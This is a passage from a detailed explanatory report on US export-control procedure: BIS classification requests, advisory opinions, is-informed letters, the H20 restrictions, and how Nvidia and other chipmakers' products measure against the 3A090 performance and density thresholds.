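The rule protects State's authority but does not prevent the kind of mistake GAO described. It puts the risk of such a mistake on the exporter, which may be less likely to spot it than officials from three departments would be. An exporter whose product has military origins can reduce the risk by first asking State for a commodity jurisdiction determination, but this can also be slow. In GAO's study, 62% of those determinations took longer than the 95-day limit. One company waited more than a year for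 State to decide that Commerce controlled its item, and could not compete for a large contract in China in the meantime.

### Parts that resemble ordinary ones

State and Defense take part in one kind of classification. Under section 748.3(e), a company can ask the government to confirm that a part is not "specially designed" even though it differs from an ordinary part and so does not qualify for the (b)(3) release. The two parts must have the same performance capabilities and only minor differences in form or fit.

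The company that put a thinner housing on its fuel pump for a military aircraft could use this procedure. It would have to describe every change in form and fit, and explain why none of them significantly affected the aircraft's performance. Tests showing unchanged performance would help.

Officials from Commerce, State and Defense then consider how closely the pump resembles the ordinary one, what it contributes to the aircraft, and whether a release would be consistent with national security and US commitments to other countries. If all three departments agree to the release, BIS gives the pump a new classification, which may be EAR99. Otherwise, the pump stays in a catch-all paragraph such as 9A610.x. BIS may return the request without a decision if the applicant sends too little information or sends it late.

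A favourable answer has more legal force than an ordinary ruling because it takes the pump out of the definition of "specially designed" by itself. Release (b)(1) in that definition covers parts that the departments have cleared in this way. The answer does not count as a finding that Commerce has jurisdiction, even though the State Department took part in the decision.

### Encryption products

For encryption, the EAR combine self-classification with official review. Most encryption exporters want to use Licence Exception ENC, which allows them to send their products to most countries without individual licences. The steps they must take before using it depend on the product.

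For many ordinary products, the exporter chooses the ECCN and can start shipping under the exception at once. It then sends the government a self-classification report by 1 February, listing the products it exported in the previous calendar year and their codes. Since 2021, BIS has exempted most mass-market products, such as consumer software on general sale, from the report. The report gives officials a list of companies' own classifications, which they lack for most other goods. Officials see it only after the exports have begun, so it helps them find errors but does not prevent the first shipments.

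More sensitive products require a classification request. They include certain high-capacity network equipment, non-public source code, and products that use non-standard cryptography. The applicant must answer a separate list of technical questions about the encryption. A coordinator at Fort Meade, the Maryland base that houses the National Security Agency, reviews the request.

Encryption accounted for about 30% of the classification requests that BIS completed in fiscal year 2023. The average wait of 201 days matters less for these applicants because they can generally begin to use the exception 30 days after filing, even if BIS has not yet ruled. The 30-day count stops if officials need more information. Some sensitive products still need a licence for certain buyers, such as foreign governments.

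### Artificial intelligence models

In January 2025 BIS added section 748.3(f), a procedure for AI developers. It accompanied a new entry, ECCN 4E091, which BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced for the weights of certain advanced models. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. The entry covered closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish their weights.

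The procedure let a developer ask BIS to confirm that its model fell outside the entry because the developer had used too little computation to train it. A closed model was exempt if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than someone would need to train a model as capable as the best one with public weights. Capability was judged by an average of widely used benchmarks. The threshold would have moved each time a developer published the weights of a stronger model.

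This would have been an unusual thing to classify. A drone's maker can measure the drone's endurance directly. A model developer would have known how many operations it had used, but it would also have needed an estimate of what it takes to match someone else's model, and it could have disputed both the benchmarks and the estimate. A ruling might also have soon become outdated in the developer's favour, because a stronger public model would have raised the threshold.

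Entry 4E091 was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Days before the rule's main compliance date of 15 May 2025, BIS decided not to enforce it, so developers never had to comply. BIS removed 4E091 from the control list on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reports. Since then, there has been no entry to test a model against in a request under paragraph (f).

### Confidential rulings

Exporters cannot look up how BIS classified a competitor's product. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that underlies the EAR, requires BIS to withhold classification requests and its answers to them from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. This also applies to requests under the Freedom of Information Act. An applicant can publish the ruling it received, as Nvidia does on its lookup page.

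US Customs and Border Protection, by contrast, publishes its rulings on the tariff codes of imported goods in a searchable database. An importer of bicycle helmets can read how officials classified other helmets and why. Before revoking or changing a ruling that has been in effect for at least 60 days, the agency generally has to publish the proposal and invite comments.

Some secrecy in export control is justified. A request may contain the specifications of an unreleased chip or reveal which limit a product narrowly avoids, and competitors and foreign buyers could use that information. But the customs service also handles trade secrets, and it lets applicants ask it to leave them out of the published version. BIS could in principle publish its interpretation of an entry without the product's details, although even a short summary might identify the maker of a rare product.

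Confidentiality makes it harder to keep classifications consistent. If two companies receive different codes for equivalent products, they may not find out, and a third company classifying its own product can learn nothing from either ruling. BIS may also receive the same question repeatedly from companies that cannot see the earlier answers, which adds to the queue. State learned of Commerce's mistake on the explosive detectors because a competitor knew what the other company was exporting, which competitors won't always know.

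### Whether to ask

A request is most worthwhile when an entry is unclearly worded, the two possible codes lead to different licence requirements, and the company expects to sell the product for years. A ruling also helps a manufacturer with many distributors, because each of them can cite it instead of repeating the analysis. A request is less useful when the company is unsure mainly because it lacks technical figures for its product. It would have to supply those figures to BIS anyway, and once it had them it might be able to classify the product itself.

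The main argument against requesting a classification is the wait. At the 2023 average, a company that releases a new model every year could spend more than half the year waiting for an answer, then have to ask again about the next model. Section 748.3 does not require an exporter to stop shipping in the meantime. But if the company has written in Block 24 that it cannot choose between two codes, and then ships without a licence under the more convenient one, there is a written record that it doubted the classification. It is safer to treat the product as controlled until BIS answers, though this may mean losing sales.

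A company also has to consider what it will do with an unwelcome answer. If BIS decides that a product the company has sold for three years as EAR99 belongs under a controlled entry, the company must change the product's classification for future sales and check whether earlier sales needed licences. Some companies may therefore prefer not to ask. Not asking does not make the earlier shipments lawful, and a company that avoids an official answer because it suspects what it will be is in a worse position than one that made an honest mistake.

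For a single sale, an exporter may do better to assume the stricter code and apply for a licence. In fiscal year 2023, licence applications took 38 days on average, compared with 201 for classifications. A licence would cover only the sale described in the application, while a classification could support every later sale of the same version of the product. The long waits that some exporters reported in 2026 make applying for a licence less attractive, especially for advanced chips. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that is putting more emphasis on enforcement and engaging less with industry, which gives exporters more reason to want an official answer but makes one harder to get.

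## Advisory opinions, published guidance and letters that override a classification

An exporter that knows its product's ECCN may still be unsure how BIS interprets another part of the EAR, or whether BIS would approve a particular sale. It can ask for an advisory opinion or consult BIS's published guidance. BIS can also write to a company unprompted and require a licence for a product that would not normally need one under its ECCN.

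### What an advisory opinion covers

An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to a question about the EAR. It can cover any provision of the regulations, whereas a classification covers only the Commerce Control List. An exporter can also describe a planned sale and ask whether it needs a licence and whether BIS is likely to grant one.

| | Classification request | Advisory opinion |
|---|---|---|
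| Question | Which ECCN, if any, describes the item? | What does a rule mean, or does this sale need a licence? |
| How to apply | SNAP-R | Letter, email or the BIS website |
| Time limit for BIS | 14 calendar days | 30 calendar days |

Someone who asks only what a rule means needs to supply little more than the question and contact details. For a question about a sale, BIS asks for model numbers, the ECCN if the applicant knows it, enough technical detail to check that code, and all available information on the parties and the intended use. A company that asks about a buyer may therefore learn that it has misclassified the product.

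A favourable advisory opinion does not bind BIS to issue a licence later. One practical reason is that officials from the Defense, Energy and State Departments also review licence applications (GAO, *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, 2024). Licensing policy may also change after BIS gives its opinion. A company with a favourable opinion about a planned sale would be wise to make the contract conditional on the licence.

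The few published opinions that show both the request date and the reply date suggest that BIS misses this time limit too. In May 2013 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade group, asked how the definition of "specially designed" applied to chip dies with several uses. BIS replied seven months later, in *Application of "specially designed" to multipurpose die, standard packages, and integrated circuits* (2013).

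BIS publishes only a selection of its opinions, some with identifying details removed. Its *Advisory Opinions* page lists about 40, on subjects including artwork for Cuba and bullet-proof windscreens. Only four date from after 2014, the latest from September 2023, and none mentions the advanced computing entries in its title. A chip exporter with a question about those entries is unlikely to find a precedent there.

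### Two opinions on cloud computing

In an opinion of 13 January, BIS (2009) considered companies that rent out computing capacity over the internet. The applicant asked five questions:

1. **Is the service subject to the EAR?** No, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. If it sends the user controlled software, or manuals that are not publicly available, the EAR do apply to those.
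2. **Do the restrictions on US persons' activities apply?** Yes. A provider needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.
3. **Is the provider the exporter of the data its customers produce?** Generally not, because the customer gets the main benefit from exporting the data.
4. **Do the access limits in the licence exception for computers apply?** The exception barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using machines exported under it. BIS decided that the bar did not apply when a user could draw on several machines at once and it was impossible to tell which.
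5. **Must the provider ask about a customer's nationality?** No, but it should consider the user's location if it knows that the user will be involved in certain missile activities.

BIS answered 90 days after it received the request and 60 days after the applicant sent further information. It relied on the facts in the applicant's letter and a later email, and warned that different facts might lead to different obligations.

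In September 2014 another applicant asked whether the same reasoning covered an online shop whose customers run software on the seller's servers instead of downloading it. BIS agreed in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). Because no software was exported, foreign governments could use certain encryption programs on a US server without a licence, even where sending them a copy would have required one. The programs were classified under the controlled entry 5D002 in either case. The answer depended on what counts as an export, which a classification request could not have settled.

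Morrison Foerster describes a remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, under which a data centre's supplier may need a licence to export advanced chips even if renting them out is not itself an export. These opinions therefore do not give cloud companies blanket permission to rent out such chips.

### Frequently asked questions

BIS posts answers to frequently asked questions (FAQs) after issuing major rules, partly in response to complaints that the rules are unclear. An FAQ explains a regulation but cannot amend it, so the regulation prevails if the two conflict. An exporter that followed the FAQ can still show good faith.

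The difference matters when a rule contains a mistake. In BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), an exporter pointed out that a new licence exception covered computers containing chips at the 3A090.b level, but that 4A090.b, where those computers would belong, was blank. BIS told exporters to check such computers against the exception's requirements anyway and promised to revise the entry.

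The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) welcomed an earlier FAQ that said certain controls on chip factories did not cover assembly, testing and packaging plants that leave a chip's technology level unchanged, but it asked BIS to put that statement in the rule itself. A company planning a plant would have good reason to prefer a rule, since BIS can change a web page more easily than a regulation.

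Sometimes BIS declines to answer a question in an FAQ and suggests requesting an advisory opinion. In December 2023 a commenter asked about research plants that make prototype chips but do not sell them and are not capable of serial production. The EAR restrict supplies to certain Chinese facilities where chip "production" occurs, but they define "development" as everything before serial production, including prototypes and pilot runs. Under that definition, such a plant seems to do only development. But BIS had said that the restriction covered research plants that might not manufacture in volume, and it confirmed elsewhere in the same FAQs that such plants count as "facilities".

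BIS encouraged the commenter to send more details, for instance in a request for an advisory opinion. The answer could be important for suppliers because this restriction extends to EAR99 goods, so even correctly classified tubing might need a licence. BIS had some reason to ask for details, since whether a plant is capable of serial production depends on its equipment. But an advisory opinion would go to one company, and other suppliers with the same question might never see it.

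### The guidance of May and June 2026

BIS also publishes guidance on how it will enforce a rule. Its guidance of 31 May 2026 concerned the headquarters requirement of November 2023, which also applies to the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in Macau or a D:5 country.

The AI Diffusion Rule had moved only the part for .a chips, from section 744.23 of the EAR to section 742.6. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, exporters had to work out whether the moved part was still in effect. That June, Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is 'Incredibly Unclear,' Industry Officials Say* (2025) quoted industry officials on the uncertainty, including a consultant who was not yet comfortable telling clients to ignore the Diffusion Rule.

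BIS settled the question a year later. It reasoned that the headquarters requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never covered sales to these companies. Genuine data-centre operators could keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice". BIS also referred readers to its procedure for disclosing violations.

Parts of the guidance mentioned only ".a" items, but on 17 June BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covers products in the .z paragraphs. An encryption device under 5A002.z that contains a .a chip is therefore covered.

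People disagreed about whether BIS had restated the law or closed a gap. A BIS spokesperson told reporters that the requirements had "been in place since 2023", according to Quartz (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* blamed the Commerce Department for creating an opening in May 2025 and said it was unclear how many chips had gone through it. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, described a dispute among Trump administration officials over whether their own policy had left a gap. Two days before the guidance, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" had begun to circulate in Washington.

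BIS has the better legal argument. It had not removed the requirement from the EAR, and a promise not to enforce a rule does not repeal it. The opposite reading would also mean that a Chinese company's subsidiary in some countries needed a licence for the weaker .b chips but not for the stronger ones, which is odd, because the requirement for the .b chips had stayed in section 744.23. An exporter that noticed this should have asked BIS before shipping.

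But the confusion was real, and BIS let it continue for a year. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes "industry-wide confusion" that could have led to inadvertent violations in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). Another firm, Hogan Lovells, warns in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* that BIS could now penalise such sales under strict liability, without having to show that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules. BIS did not explain in the guidance how it would treat a company that had shipped in good faith before 31 May 2026.

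### How an "is informed" letter works

Advisory opinions and published guidance interpret existing requirements. With an "is informed" letter, BIS tells a company that it must have a licence for particular items, uses or customers, even if the items' ECCN and destination would not otherwise require one.

BIS's power to issue these letters comes from the end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of the EAR. Many of these controls apply only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, about a prohibited use. That can be hard to establish for a chip that a commercial data centre and a weapons laboratory could both use. A letter removes the uncertainty for the company that receives it, because BIS states that the risk is unacceptable and the company then needs a licence for whatever the letter covers.

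BIS can impose the new requirement without changing the ECCN or showing that the company classified the product wrongly, because the requirement is based on the risk of a particular use or user. It also does not have to amend the control list, which would change the rules for every exporter.

BIS can also send a "red flag" letter, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The letter puts the company on notice of warning signs that it must investigate before shipping, but it does not stop a sale.

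### The letters of August 2022

On 31 August 2022 Nvidia and AMD, another US chip designer, disclosed that the government had restricted sales of their most powerful AI chips to China and Russia. Nvidia's restriction covered the A100, the forthcoming H100 and systems containing either chip. It also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips, according to the filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*.

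The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would go to a military use or user in either country. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *Trade Matters* (2022), traced the requirement to section 744.21, which lets BIS send such a letter when it finds that risk unacceptable. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales (Fortune, 2022).

Nvidia could not have classified the A100 under 3A090 at the time, because the entry did not yet exist. BIS created it in a rule issued on 7 October 2022, which put the requirements of the earlier letters into the EAR, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) explains. For a little over five weeks after the disclosure, Nvidia therefore needed a licence for a chip that no advanced computing entry described.

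### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to perform below the 3A090 limits. The Institute for Progress placed it under 3A991 or 4A994, which are outside the advanced computing controls. Nvidia sold it freely in China until April 2025.

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China or another D:5 country, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there (Nvidia, 2025). The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, and interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which it can exchange data with other chips. The H20 had been below 3A090's limits on processing performance, so the government restricted it by a different measure.

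The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China. Section 744.23 already restricted the supply of chips for that purpose, including chips classified under 3A991 and 4A994. The classification that kept the H20 out of 3A090 therefore brought it under section 744.23.

Shortly before Nvidia disclosed the notice, the Institute for Progress urged BIS to send one. It estimated that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. To stay below the EAR's supercomputer threshold, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres, each with fewer than about 2,700. The institute thought this unlikely because AI companies benefit greatly from having many chips in one place. Its calculation is good evidence of risk but does not prove where the buyers would have installed the chips.

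On 14 April the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. AMD, which received a similar notice about its MI308 chip, expected a charge of up to about $800 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*. A Commerce spokesperson said the new requirements applied to the two chips "and their equivalents".

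Three months later the government changed course. On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant the licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the H20 restriction had been "a negotiating chip" in trade talks with China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*. He also argued that Huawei and other Chinese companies already had an equivalent chip. The Institute for Progress had disputed this in April, saying that Huawei's newest chip ran trained AI models more slowly than the H20 and that Huawei could not make enough of the chips.

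John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, had supported the April restriction, and he asked Commerce to explain the change. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, said China had finally succeeded in making national security controls negotiable.

The July 2025 promise was to grant licences, so Nvidia still had to apply for them. Since January 2026, the conditions for case-by-case review of the more powerful H200 have included proof of sufficient supply in the United States and testing by an independent US laboratory, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

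Nvidia could have classified the H20 correctly and still been unable to ship it. The chip had the same specifications and ECCN on 10 April 2025 as on 8 April. A careful classification file would have protected Nvidia against a charge that it had misread 3A090, but it would not have helped the company predict a limit based on memory bandwidth, which was not one of that entry's tests for processors.

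### Predictability and speed

Chip companies plan products years ahead, so the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS in January 2023 to make its plans more "transparent and predictable". It wanted BIS to publish major rules as proposals first and give companies time to prepare. It also objected to BIS's reported use of private letters to authorise supplies to four foreign-owned chip factories in China, because suppliers could not tell what the letters allowed. It asked instead for a public licence lasting at least two years.

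Letters that restrict sales can also put the companies that receive them at an unfair disadvantage. Nancy Fischer, a trade lawyer at Pillsbury, complained that a company with a letter might have to stop selling to China while a rival without one carried on. She said BIS was sending such letters more often, to get ahead of its own rules on emerging technologies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported that Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in the House of Representatives, asked Commerce in 2022 why some companies seemed to have received letters and others had not. BIS gave Congress a first batch of 13 letters that November but had sent no more when the House Foreign Affairs Committee issued its *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023).

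BIS answers that advance notice gives buyers time to stockpile. It gave GAO this reason for putting its 2022 and 2023 chip rules into effect before public comment ended, and the argument applies at least as well to letters. According to the Institute for Progress, plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before BIS adopted them in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

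The risk of stockpiling is a good reason to act before publishing a rule, but it does not justify leaving competitors under different requirements for long. In 2022 BIS published a rule within weeks of sending its letters, and every exporter could then check its products against the limits.

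## How chipmakers tested their products against the advanced computing entries

After BIS turned its letters of August 2022 into a published rule that October, chip companies could classify their processors using figures from their own data sheets. Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 that did arithmetic just as fast but fell outside the rule because its links to other chips were slower. BIS rewrote the test a year later, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the new limits.

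### The October 2022 test

The first version of 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) put into effect on 21 October 2022, covered a chip only if it met two conditions:

1. It had, or someone could program it to have, a total two-way transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more with other chips. Links to volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, did not count.
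2. Its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works with. Many AI chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same result for both. In an example from BIS, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TOPS at 16 bits.

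The speed was the theoretical peak, which BIS assumed to be the highest figure in the maker's manual or brochure. It had to be the figure for "dense" calculations. Some chips can skip certain zeros in "sparse" data. Nvidia's data sheets often print the speed for sparse data, which is twice as high, so an exporter that copied it would double the result.

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists a dense peak of 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is 4% above the limit. The chip's NVLink connections to other Nvidia processors carry 600 GB/s, and its PCIe connection adds about 64 GB/s, so the A100 met both conditions.

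The A800 had the same processing score, 4,992, but Nvidia had cut NVLink to 400 GB/s. With PCIe, the total was about 464 GB/s, so 3A090 did not cover the chip. Nvidia made the same change to the H100 for China, and the resulting H800 still had a processing score more than three times the limit. Intel sold a Chinese version of its Gaudi 2 accelerator with 21 Ethernet ports instead of 24. Each port carried 25 GB/s, counting both directions, so the Ethernet total fell from 600 GB/s to 525 GB/s.

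Chips not covered by 3A090 usually fell under 3A991.p, which BIS created in the same rule. This entry covers chips with at least 8 TOPS or a transfer rate of at least 150 GB/s, which even a modest graphics processor can reach. BIS controls these chips only for anti-terrorism reasons, so an ordinary commercial sale to China did not need a licence because of this classification alone.

### What counts as an operation

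The processing score was harder to calculate than BIS's example suggests. The 2022 text had separate methods for units that execute machine instructions, for "primitive computational units" such as artificial neurons, and for analogue units. For chips that combined different types of unit, chipmakers had to add up the results.

BIS counted 2N − 1 operations each time a primitive unit with N inputs updated its output. A circuit that multiplies A by B and adds C, the basic step in most AI calculations, has three inputs, so BIS counted five operations where the industry counts two.

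The bit length was also open to dispute, because BIS used the longest input or output. AI processors often multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products as 32-bit numbers. On a literal reading, the A100 would have scored 312 × 32 = 9,984. The A100 was over the limit either way, but a chip half as fast could have been above it on one reading and below it on the other.

Companies raised several of these problems in their comments on the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) replied when it published the new test. One commenter said that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry did not use the term consistently. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it. Another commenter pointed out that the rule counted "bit-manipulation" operations, which could mean almost any data processing.

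The same commenter asked about a component for a router or switch that reached the limits but would otherwise belong in the telecommunications or information security entries. BIS replied that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment or parts designed for it, but said some of these items could fall under the information security entries. Those entries also cover general-purpose computing equipment with encryption, so the maker of a fast network processor that encrypts data must still decide whether its product is telecommunications equipment or a computing device.

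Field-programmable logic devices posed a different problem, because they have no fixed function when they leave the factory and their speed depends on how the customer configures them. A commenter asked BIS either to publish a manual on calculating their theoretical speed or to use the measures it already applied to such devices in other entries. BIS considered a practitioner's guide but decided to simplify the formula instead. The new text still lists programmable logic devices and still uses the theoretical maximum. The change helps most when the maker publishes a peak figure for multiplication and addition.

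A commenter asked BIS to define "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", the first condition of the 2022 test. When it introduced the revised rule, BIS replied that it was keeping this measure in 3A090. But the revised entry contains no transfer rate, although 3A991.p still does. Exporters have to follow the text of the entry rather than BIS's reply.

### The October 2023 test

The new version took effect on 17 November 2023. It uses two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

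TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

"MacTOPS" is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate calculations, in trillions per second. Each calculation computes D = A × B + C. The formula includes a 2 because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. A data sheet that uses this convention already includes the 2, so the exporter can multiply the sheet's dense figure by the bit length.

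The bit length is now that of the longest input to the multiplication, and the length of the output no longer matters. If a chip has different TPP values at different bit lengths, the highest one counts.

For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the limits work out as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
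| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| Any other combination | | Neither |

The table slightly simplifies the regulation, because BIS put no upper TPP limit on one of the two tests in paragraph .b. That test covers any chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 to under 5.92. AMD's MI250 has a 16-bit peak of about 362 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 5,790, on two dies with a combined area of about 1,450 mm². Its density is about 4.0, so, read literally, it meets a test in both .a and .b. An exporter could not safely choose .b, because the chip meets the 4,800 TPP threshold in .a.

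BIS added the density limits to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Nvidia's L4, for example, is a low-power data-centre processor with a TPP of about 1,940, so three of them together exceed the TPP of an A100. Without a density test, a buyer could have bought the three without a licence.

The Semiconductor Industry Association argued in January 2024 that high density should not subject a chip with a TPP below 4,800 to the strictest treatment. It saw no national security reason to do so, since BIS itself treated chips below 4,800 as less powerful. The association has a point about individual chips, but BIS was concerned with what buyers could build from many of them. Three L4s have a higher combined TPP than one A100, but they would probably not train a model as well because they would lose time exchanging data over slower links. The density limit therefore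 overstates the danger of some small chips, but removing it would have again let buyers get around the controls by combining many of them.

BIS left the limits for .a and .b unchanged when it reissued the full entry in February 2025. By then it had added paragraph .c for high-bandwidth memory that transfers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Paragraph .c does not cover memory packaged with a logic chip if the package's main function is processing, so an AI processor with built-in memory is still tested under .a and .b.

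### Which silicon counts

A larger die area lowers a chip's density, so a company near the limit has a reason to count as much silicon as it can. The rule counts only logic dies made with "non-planar" transistors, the three-dimensional designs used in modern processors. In December 2023 BIS answered questions about how to apply this:

- Memory built into a logic die counts, because the exporter must use the area of the whole die.
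- Chiplets, small dies combined in one package, count if they are logic and use non-planar transistors. Chiplets with older, planar transistors do not.
- If logic dies sit on top of one another, the area of every level counts.
- High-bandwidth memory does not count.

The choice of area can change a chip's classification. Suppose a data-centre chip has a TPP of 2,300, and its package holds two stacked logic dies of 350 mm² each and a planar chiplet of 300 mm². The correct area is 700 mm², which gives a density of 3.3 and puts the chip in paragraph .b. If the exporter measured only the footprint of the stack, the density would be 6.6 and the chip would appear to belong in .a. If it added the planar chiplet to the 700 mm², the density would fall to 2.3 and the chip would appear to be outside both paragraphs.

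Under BIS's answers, a company cannot lower performance density by adding cheap silicon from an old production line, but it can still do so by enlarging the logic die itself, for example by adding memory or leaving part of the die switched off. Large modern dies are expensive to make, however.

A reseller may not be able to do this calculation, because data sheets often omit the die area. BIS told such companies to authorise BIS to contact the designer when they file a notification for a chip, and said it would probably have the die area already. But the reseller has to choose a code before filing, so in practice it depends on the designer.

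### The figures for six Nvidia chips

The figures below are for the versions of the A100, A800 and H100 that connect through NVLink. The speeds and areas come from Nvidia's data sheets and architecture papers, except those for the H20, which come from specifications that circulated when Nvidia introduced the chip. All speeds are for dense operations.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
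|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090 | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Outside | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989.5 at 16 bits | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090 | 3A090.a |
| L4 | 242.5 at 8 bits | 1,940 | 294.5 | 6.6 | Outside | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 at 16 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside | Outside |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 at 8 bits | 5,285 | 608.5 | 8.7 | Outside | 3A090.a |

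The A100's TPP exceeds the 4,800 limit by 192 points. Even with a TPP slightly below 4,800, it would have been in paragraph .a because its density is 2% above the 5.92 limit. The A800 has the same figures, and its slower links no longer made a difference once BIS dropped the transfer rate from the test. The H100's TPP and density are each about 3.3 times the limit, so no plausible argument about rounding or die area could take it out of the paragraph.

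The L4 is in .a only because of its density, which is about 11% above 5.92.

The H20 meets neither test in paragraph .b. The first requires a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6. The H20's density is 2.9, but its TPP is 2,368, which is 1.3% too low. It would have met this test with a peak of 150 trillion operations per second at 16 bits instead of 148. Its TPP is high enough for the second test, but its density is 9% below the required 3.2.

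The H20's large die helps keep it out of paragraph .b. The chip is a slowed version of the H100 design, and BIS counts the whole logic die, including any parts that Nvidia switched off. With the same TPP on a die of 740 mm² or less, the chip's performance density would have reached 3.2 and paragraph .b would have covered it.

The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has no NVLink, and its PCIe connection carries about 64 GB/s, far below the 2022 transfer limit. The 2023 test brought it into paragraph .a because its TPP is 10% above the 4,800 threshold.

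### Designed or marketed for data centres

A note in the 2023 rule excludes a chip from paragraphs .a and .b if its TPP is below 4,800 and it is neither designed nor marketed for data centres. A company that builds a chip for games but advertises it to data-centre operators therefore loses the exclusion and has to apply the full test.

Nvidia's L4 and its RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, use the same type of die, the AD104. The gaming card is faster, with a TPP of about 2,560 and a performance density of 8.7, but it is outside 3A090 because Nvidia sells it for desktop computers. The slower L4 is in 3A090.a.

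A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more stays in paragraph .a but can qualify for Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), a licence exception BIS created in 2023. Data-centre chips in paragraph .b can also qualify, but those in paragraph .a cannot. The exporter notifies BIS before the first shipment to China and waits up to 25 days to learn whether it can use the exception or must apply for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) later moved most sales to other listed countries into a separate exception that needs no notification.

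A US exporter could therefore try to sell the RTX 4090 to China through a notification. Nvidia instead released the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market, with about 11% fewer processor cores. Its advertised peak, halved to remove the effect of sparsity, gives a TPP of about 4,710. That is 2% below the limit, so as a gaming card it is outside 3A090 despite a performance density of 7.7.

BIS did not define "datacenter" in the entry. The Semiconductor Industry Association proposed "a facility that provides shared access to applications and data" through complex computing, storage and network infrastructure. The association wanted to separate large shared sites, where companies train AI models, from the many smaller sites where they only run the models. But a company that trains models on its own private cluster might argue that it does not share access with anyone, so this definition could have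 missed some of the sites that worried BIS most.

The association also asked BIS to exclude mass-market chips that anyone can buy from stock and install without much help, as the EAR already do for some software. That exclusion could have covered the RTX 4090 regardless of its TPP. The February 2025 text includes neither the definition nor the exclusion.

Without a definition, the company needs evidence of its intentions. A NAC notification must include the TPP, the density and a data sheet or other document showing what the designer intended and how the company markets the chip. Nvidia could cite the licence terms for its GeForce gaming drivers, which have restricted use in data centres since 2017. Some buyers put gaming cards in servers anyway, but this does not by itself change the code, because the note depends on design and marketing. The note does not specify whose marketing counts,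 so a reseller that advertises gaming cards for AI servers would be unwise to assume that only Nvidia's advertising matters.

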